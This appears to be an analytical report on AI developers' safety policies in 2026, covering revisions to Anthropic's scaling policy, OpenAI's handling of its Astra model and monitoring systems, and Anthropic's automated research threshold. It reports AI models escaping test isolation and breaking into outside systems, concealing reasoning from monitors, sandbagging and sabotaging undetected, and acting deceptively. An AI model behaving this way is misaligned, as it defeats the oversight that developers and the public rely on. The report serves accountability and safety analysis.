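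The argument therefore depends heavily on how rivals respond to a pause. Anthropic's fear is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody had seen a leading developer pause alone and lose its influence. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals cut their own research somewhat when one laboratory almost stopped, and the probability of catastrophe fell. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but said it was likely enough to prepare for. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains the same concession.

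Later events give some reason to doubt that a developer that slows down will be alone. Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, after a series of incidents involving misaligned models. But slowing one stage of training sets a developer back much less than a pause would, and both companies may have had problems of their own to fix.

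The claim that it is hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold has better support. Anthropic's biology tests had given ambiguous results, and misalignment is at least as hard to test for. Cotra wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that good scores may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests.

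But ambiguity alone is a poor reason to abandon the promise. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic already handled ambiguous cases by acting as though the model had crossed the threshold. This caused fairly little disruption with Claude Opus 4 because the safeguards were ready. If the safeguards do not exist, the same precaution could stop the company for months or years over a false alarm. The new policy does not remove the difficulty, since someone still has to judge whether an argument is strong.

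Anthropic supported its claim that one company cannot build the necessary safeguards by citing RAND's level 5 security, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND had described this level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. But the new policy recommends roughly level 4 for the industry. Karnofsky also made a weaker claim, that Anthropic could not reach its next security level in time without a pause. The old promise was meant for this case, in which a model is ready before its safeguards.

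Cooperation would make the task easier, though. A company acting alone has to defend its model weights against all other developers, but under the new recommendations, developers bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats. Anthropic had also hoped governments would be helping by the time it reached the higher thresholds, but the American political climate had turned against regulation.

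Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could also have promised to pause unless an equally capable rival went ahead without safeguards, which would have addressed the fear of pausing alone while keeping much more of the original rule. Anthropic adopted a narrower version of this idea.

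### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of the policy contains promises that depend on competitors. Most of it concerns "highly capable" models, which are those past the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence that triggers the promise | What Anthropic promises | Delay required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
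| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

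The appendix does not require a delay merely because a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic addresses that danger through its separate promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

The appendix also reverses the effect of uncertainty. Anthropic does not have to delay if it is unsure about its competitors, whereas in 2025 it had to add safeguards if it was unsure about a model. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and says it will use its best judgement.

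The size of Anthropic's lead over its competitors limits how long it must delay to work on safety. If it were four months ahead and needed nine months to build adequate safeguards, it would have to wait about four months and could then proceed without them. This is still a real concession, because a company with a lead normally wants to use it to make money or get further ahead.

The promise to match careful competitors is closest to the conditional promise described earlier, which depends on Anthropic being able to observe its rival. Suppose Anthropic obtains strong evidence about a careful rival with probability v, never mistakes a careless rival for a careful one, and races whenever the promise does not bind it. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a rival that holds earns 3 if Anthropic also holds and 0 if Anthropic races, for an average of 3v. A rival that races earns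 1, because Anthropic races too. The rival therefore does better by holding only if v is above 1/3.

The condition is harder to meet when there are several rivals, because Anthropic needs evidence about all of them. If it had an independent 60 percent chance of getting this evidence for each of three careful rivals, it would have evidence about all three only 22 percent of the time. A single careless rival would also end the obligation.

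Anthropic hopes that developers will "invest in legible demonstrations" of their safety work. Evaluators working inside several companies could also provide evidence of that work. Without such evidence, a careful rival gains little from the promise.

General upleveling depends less on secret information, since a company that has built a good safeguard usually wants people to know about it. It could also encourage rivals to build safeguards, because a company that expects Anthropic to copy its safeguard has less reason to fear bearing the cost alone. But Anthropic decides whether its own costs would be comparable.

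Anthropic has made no promise for the case that worries it most, in which it is level with a careless competitor. In version 3.1, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover. It explained that it had always been free to do this and that the new wording only made that clearer. A rival cannot rely on this statement, because Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still have kept its word.

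Anthropic has since used this freedom. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. In an essay that month, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he argued that the industry should slow down, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

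### Arguments from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a developer's model adds to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The first version of Anthropic's policy did not allow arguments based on marginal risk, but version 3.0 allows them under certain conditions.

If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its contribution to that risk is small, its Risk Report must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument that its contribution is small plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling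 Officer approve the report, and the board and the Trust then receive it without having to approve it.

This is stricter than Google's rule, which lets the company count rivals' weak safeguards in its favour without telling anyone. It is also stricter than OpenAI's competitor clause in two ways, because Anthropic has to disclose more and needs approval from people outside its management. But OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and Anthropic has no such minimum. If every competitor's safeguards became worse, Anthropic could argue that its own had become less important, provided that the board and the Trust agreed.

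The rule also applies only if the company itself judges that the industry-wide risk is high and that marginal risk played a "major role". If it concludes that its own models pose little risk in absolute terms, it doesn't need a marginal argument, and the extra approvals aren't required. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on the quality of the risk assessment.

Anthropic must at least disclose when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. This disclosure could be useful to lawmakers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observed that a company can be better than its rivals and still not be good enough. A company that reported only its marginal risk could use its advantage over rivals to hide that it was not good enough.

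### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026. Apart from the sentence about pausing and the changes to the automated research threshold, the revisions mainly affected oversight and the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.2, from April, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and receives regular briefings. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers, whereas version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult the Trust. People outside the management can therefore question a report before any threshold makes a review compulsory.

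In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new weapons. Originally, a model reached it by significantly helping groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the new version, a model has to replace a scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, so that a well-resourced team could design and use a weapon without recruiting one. The weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19. The change lowered the harm required but raised the capability required, since replacing a leading specialist is harder than giving significant help. The new threshold is also more specific, which should make it easier to argue about whether a model has reached it.

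Version 3.4 had mixed effects on transparency. Anthropic must now say when it has redacted part of a public Risk Report, and usually aims to give a brief reason. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. Fewer people can therefore notice when a public report leaves out something important, a check that Anthropic had relied on. The version also allows a report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and allows different outside reviewers to examine different sections.

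Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

### Was the old promise unconditional?

GovAI described its initial reaction to version 3.0 as "rather negative". It noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause but was not lowering any existing safeguards. The withdrawal made no immediate difference to what users could do with Claude, but it changed what Anthropic had promised about future models, for which the safeguards would be much more expensive.

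Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger quoted earlier as thezvi, was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he read the new text as containing "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He sympathised with the difficulty of naming every red line in advance, but thought it a bad sign if a company could not name any. He slightly understates the commitments that remain, since Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 and to delay in the two situations in Appendix A. But he is right that in most cases the decision to release a model now depends on the company's own judgement.

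On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, people argued partly about whether Anthropic had given anything up. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year and led work on the new version, pointed out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

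Anthropic's description of the earlier policy supports those who had that impression. Version 3.0 states that the earlier policy committed the company to acceptable levels of absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The two accounts are compatible if the promise was unconditional while in force but the company could withdraw it. Staff and customers who thought the company could not back out may have trusted the promise more than the text justified.

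Anthropic's defenders can reply that openly revising a promise is better than quietly breaking it. The company announced the change, explained its reasons and acted before any model had required a pause. An open revision also gives rivals and governments time to respond. Anthropic had been less open about changing an earlier promise to define ASL-4 in advance. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's version history page did not explicitly mention that change, which readers could find only in a linked document comparing the two texts.

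The defence is partly persuasive, but Anthropic could also have kept its promise. By revising it early, the company avoided having to choose between a pause and an embarrassing retreat under pressure. Critics could accuse it of changing its mind, a milder charge than breaking its word. Anthropic evidently found the penalty for rewriting the rule small enough to accept.

### The Roadmap's first eight months

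Anthropic's *Previous goals* archives former Roadmap goals with their original wording and target dates. Five of the goals set in February had reached some conclusion by October 19.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1 | Two projects under way by April 2 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1 | Finished on March 29 |
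| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1 | Recorded as met on July 8 |
| Check systematically that Claude's training follows its constitution | October 1 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6 |

The work on jailbreaks was the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared its results with those of people who competed for rewards between April and September. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and tied once. It needed one or two days, while the human competitions had lasted weeks or months. Anthropic designed and graded the test itself, but it had published the standard in February.

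Anthropic did less well on its goal concerning Claude's constitution, a document about how the model should behave. It had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the document. It did so at first, then stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had also planned to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, partly by seeing whether its methods could detect models it had deliberately made misaligned. It did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended". Dropping the routine checks may have been sensible, but the limited testing is more worrying because Anthropic's Risk Reports rely on those methods.

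In July, Anthropic had also changed the deadline for publishing updates to the constitution. The company originally had to publish them within 90 days of changing the document internally. It now has 90 days from when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which may be considerably later. Anthropic called this a clarification.

The security projects show both the strengths and weaknesses of goals without penalties. One project was to study what Anthropic's work would be like under extreme security, including networks isolated from the outside world. Ten days before the first stage was due in May, Anthropic postponed it to September 30 so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although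 it had done less on physical security than originally planned. The postponement, which a rigid rule could have prevented, may well have made the company safer. But a company that has simply fallen behind can give the same explanation, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the difference.

Three other goals from the Roadmap were not yet due: automated investigation of attacks, monitoring of all critical AI development, and a broad improvement in security. Anthropic added two policy goals in October, including a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due in January 2027.

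### METR reviews the Risk Reports

METR has become one of the main outside readers of the reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about automated research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

In the section on misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm. It also argued that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If it had gone unnoticed, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The section also contains a review by Claude, which is weak evidence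 on its own because the question is whether models like Claude can be trusted.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in aligning the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher level of risk. This is an important weakness in a system that is supposed to warn of danger as models improve, because limited ability is the reassurance that each new model is most likely to remove.

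They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the published report. These examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. But the policy sets a higher standard for compulsory reviews by letting reviewers publish anything except confidential information. METR had much greater access for its November review of the section on automated research.

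Even so, the reports have exposed problems that outsiders might never have heard about. Mowshowitz had doubted the reports' value, but he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report convinced him he had been wrong. He discusses several embarrassing episodes, including one in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and another in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A rival could use such disclosures against Anthropic, so making them is riskier than issuing a general statement of concern. But no outside reviewer, including METR, can use them to stop a release.

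## OpenAI's Astra model reaches the Critical cyber threshold, August 2026

Under its framework, OpenAI was still committed to pausing for models at the Critical threshold when Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause in February 2026. OpenAI first had to apply this commitment in August 2026, to its Astra model, which it released 27 days after its first public warning. The threshold explains only part of the slowdown, because OpenAI had already stopped some of its research after a security incident in July.

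### From warning to release

On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This meant Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

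OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown.

OpenAI confirmed on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and generated far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was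 reporting to the software's maintainers. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on both.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The designation took some judgement because the definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. OpenAI could have used that gap as a reason to call for more tests and carry on in the meantime, but it acted on its suspicion that the model had reached the threshold, as it had the year before with ChatGPT agent's biological capabilities.

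OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules. This fits the wording of the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had published its first list of new controls along with the warning, and by the time it confirmed that Astra was Critical, it had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. It therefore never had to say that it had a confirmed Critical model without adequate protection, which is when the promise to halt would have been hardest to keep.

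### What changed inside OpenAI

OpenAI's first change was to require that Astra run in isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools. It also added encryption and other protection for the model weights. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because staff had not moved them to environments that met the new rules. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

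OpenAI also began to monitor Astra whenever it used tools, for any purpose. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI also treats uncertainty as a reason for caution when applying the threshold itself. However, the two stages can take an hour in total, and a model that can attack computer systems without help could do considerable damage in that time.

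OpenAI at first gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this included work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but in software connected directly to the model, the task would stop.

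OpenAI had also promised in August to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's detailed safety document for the release, includes alignment evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's second stated reason for the slowdown was a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Astra was not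 involved.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

The incident and the threshold both led to new safeguards, and OpenAI often discusses the two together in its announcements. The table separates them as far as the published evidence allows.

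| Measure | Main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face | OpenAI did this immediately after the incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face | OpenAI later linked the pause to the incident, and it probably began before August 7 |
| Delay to the largest planned training run | Probably both | OpenAI wanted a more secure training environment and better evidence of alignment |
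| Monitoring training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably Hugging Face | The rule covers models below Critical |
| Monitoring all other use of tools by Astra | Threshold | OpenAI added this on August 7, when it made its finding |
| Strictest security rules for Astra workloads | Threshold | OpenAI cited Astra's possible Critical level |
| Limited access to advanced cyber functions | Threshold | OpenAI cited Astra's abilities |

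The cause of the pause in reinforcement learning is the hardest to determine. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The article also noted that the framework committed the company to a pause at Critical, and quoted OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This suggests that the framework prompted the pause. But OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on August 18. If it had ended by then, it had begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to make its infrastructure more secure.

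So the best-known part of the slowdown would probably have happened without a capability threshold. The threshold had more effect on how OpenAI handled Astra itself, internally and at release.

The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. The models that broke into Hugging Face caused damage without being designated Critical, since Astra was the first model to receive that designation from OpenAI. A threshold helps only if the developer recognises a dangerous ability before the model uses it, and OpenAI had underestimated the models involved in the break-in.

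### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much they had cost. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was on hold on August 18 and restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. The cost of the delayed launch is harder to judge because OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra.

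Monitoring requires extra computing whenever a monitored model runs. OpenAI estimated the addition at roughly 20 percent of the computing used for inference (running the model to produce output). The percentage varies considerably between tasks and doesn't apply to all of the company's computing.

Anthropic's early classifiers added a similar amount before the company found a cheaper design, and OpenAI may do the same. Until then, the monitoring is probably a better sign of OpenAI's intentions than a short pause, because the company keeps paying for it after public attention has moved on. It is still a weak commitment, because OpenAI announced the 20 percent system in a blog post and its published framework does not require the company to keep it.

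### Safeguards designed after the trigger

OpenAI's April 2025 framework clearly defined the Critical threshold, but it set almost no requirements for what would follow once a model reached it and did not specify what safeguards the model would need. OpenAI had intended to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but on August 18 it was still promising to do so.

OpenAI therefore worked out what counted as adequate while it was preparing to launch the model that had to pass. The framework also set no level of assurance, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained, and the evidence OpenAI published for Astra shows why this matters:

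- In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did.
- In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

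These improvements are large, but they are measured against an older, less capable model and don't establish how safe a Critical model needs to be. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the jailbreak requests, though other filters might have caught those. OpenAI had not said in advance what failure rate would have prevented a release, so outsiders can see that the safeguards improved but have no standard for judging whether they were good enough.

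Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had added because of Astra's abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better at controlling its written chain of thought, the reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that Astra did this mostly when instructed to, and that it was otherwise better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol.

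There is a reasonable case for choosing safeguards late, since a list written in April 2025 would probably have missed some of what OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident, such as the need to monitor tests as well as training runs. But OpenAI could have set the standard in advance and left the methods open, for instance by naming the highest rate of successful attacks it would accept. Anthropic came somewhat closer with ASL-3, which specified the attackers its safeguards had to withstand.

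### What rivals did

OpenAI's slowdown would have changed the race only if rivals had also slowed down, or if it had lasted long enough for them to take advantage of it. The release came less than four weeks after the first public warning, which gave rivals little time to respond with anything they had not already nearly finished.

Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning in 2026, as Cotra noted. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of Representative Ted Lieu's office, described recent security incidents involving AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta had disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake. Several developers thus had reasons to improve their security at about the same time, so Anthropic's slowdown does not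 show that Anthropic was following OpenAI's example, or the reverse.

OpenAI said that Astra met the framework's ordinary standard. Its announcements about Astra do not mention the competitor clause or make the slowdown conditional on what rivals did.

Self-interest could explain much of this restraint, as it does in the high-risk case of Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI could lose customers and face legal action after another incident like the one at Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) noted. Even without a promise in a framework, the Hugging Face incident probably raised OpenAI's estimate of how much racing could harm the company.

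### A second pause, and a framework still to be rewritten

OpenAI paused again within three weeks of releasing Astra, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Its monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. No model had crossed a new threshold. The episode suggests that the new monitoring was useful but that the new isolation rules had not closed every gap.

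Google gave Gemini 4 Argon a restricted launch the day before this pause ended, and Gemini 4 Carbon followed later in October. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since called for common limits across the industry and said that halting training and evaluation on its own hurt it competitively.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It aspired to safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The proposed rule would apply to every such run regardless of capability test results, whereas the 2025 framework's requirements take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level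 of capability.

OpenAI needs something of this kind because its cyber thresholds end at Critical, so the framework has no further threshold to trigger a new response if later models become even better at hacking. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both models OpenAI launched on November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were rated Critical for cybersecurity. That same level had held up a launch in August.

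The fullest account of OpenAI's current approach is *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18. EconoTimes described its three stages:

- **Research:** Models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out of the isolated environments. If a leading research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
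- **Use by employees:** OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.
- **Public release:** OpenAI runs further tests and studies the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI can also use a system called Control Room to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. This is a clear improvement on relying only on staff to investigate alerts and pause the work. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter evidence requirements slow its releases.

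OpenAI has also given more outsiders access. On November 16, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their assessments could help rivals and governments check whether OpenAI does what it has described.

The promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework had apparently not appeared by then. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists posts on monitoring, misalignment and Control Room between October 7 and November 9, but no new version of the framework, and OpenAI was still rating its models by the old thresholds on November 17. Its practice had therefore become stricter than its published rule. This is better than the opposite, but a company can drop a practice more quietly than a written commitment. If OpenAI no longer monitored every internal use of tools,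 for example, outsiders could not detect the change by comparing versions of the framework.

### Restraint that no capability threshold required

In April 2026, four months before OpenAI's warning about Astra, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, although Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The organisations were to use the model to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent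 some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model for about two months, though its own rules did not require it. This is fairly good evidence that the company was worried about misuse. It is not evidence of a commitment, because a rival could not have known in March that Anthropic would do this, or planned around it. The restriction also benefited Anthropic, which avoided blame for attacks that a general release might have made possible.

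OpenAI and Google later placed similar limits on access to their strongest cyber functions. Anthropic's example may have made this easier, as its "race to the top" theory predicts. But each company faced the same danger, and giving defenders a head start is an obvious response. The companies adopted this practice even though their cyber thresholds differed and Anthropic had none.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. It announced the decision on September 28, during its second pause. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had also shown more deception in tests.

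OpenAI never released this version. Customers still had recent models, because OpenAI released two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra, and continued to sell GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks after the announcement. The timing may also have helped the company politically, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and were under pressure to answer for misuse of their models. Still, OpenAI abandoned a release it had already prepared, which is more than the Critical designation had required in August.

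The framework had some bearing on this decision, because OpenAI had said that any model with Astra's hacking abilities needed protection against misaligned actions, and GPT-6.1 Astra presumably had those abilities. But a capability threshold could not have distinguished that model from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had designated Critical and released. The two models differed in how they behaved when they had a chance to exceed their instructions. OpenAI has not published a score on its alignment tests below which it must withhold a model, so rivals cannot predict when it will withhold another.

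## Anthropic reaches its automated research threshold, November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its share offering documents that it had met the automated research threshold, on which most of its promises about competitors depend. It based this finding on models it expected to build. Three weeks later, the company announced that it was delaying training its next model, although the policy probably did not require a delay.

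### Two routes to the threshold

The threshold concerns AI that can do AI research, because faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic can reach it by replacement or by acceleration. Replacement means that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Acceleration has three parts:

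- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. It has to compare the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
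- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

In the policy's example, a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of scaleup into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If computing power still grew only threefold, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). So making researchers twice as productive would probably not be enough.

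### Why Anthropic redefined it

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. It described the April change, in version 3.1, as partly substantive and meant to better reflect its "underlying intent". The July change, in version 3.4, dealt with a harder case, in which AI doubles the pace of progress compared with what it would be without AI, yet progress is no faster than before. This could happen if new ideas became so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate.

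Anthropic decided that this would not count, because AI's help might only offset a slowdown from other causes and leave the trend unchanged. The threshold is meant to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Anthropic conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The exclusion makes sense for that purpose. A company in this position would still rely on AI for much of its research, which would give a misaligned model many opportunities for sabotage, but the policy covers sabotage under a separate threshold.

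Anthropic also changed how it handles uncertainty. In 2025, it had to act unless it could show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Now it considers the automated research threshold met only "if we determine" that one of the two routes applies. The difference mattered in August, when the company's estimate was very close to 2.

### A factor of 1.97

The August 2026 Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

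In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speedup of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly 2" was a more informative description than "less than 2". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

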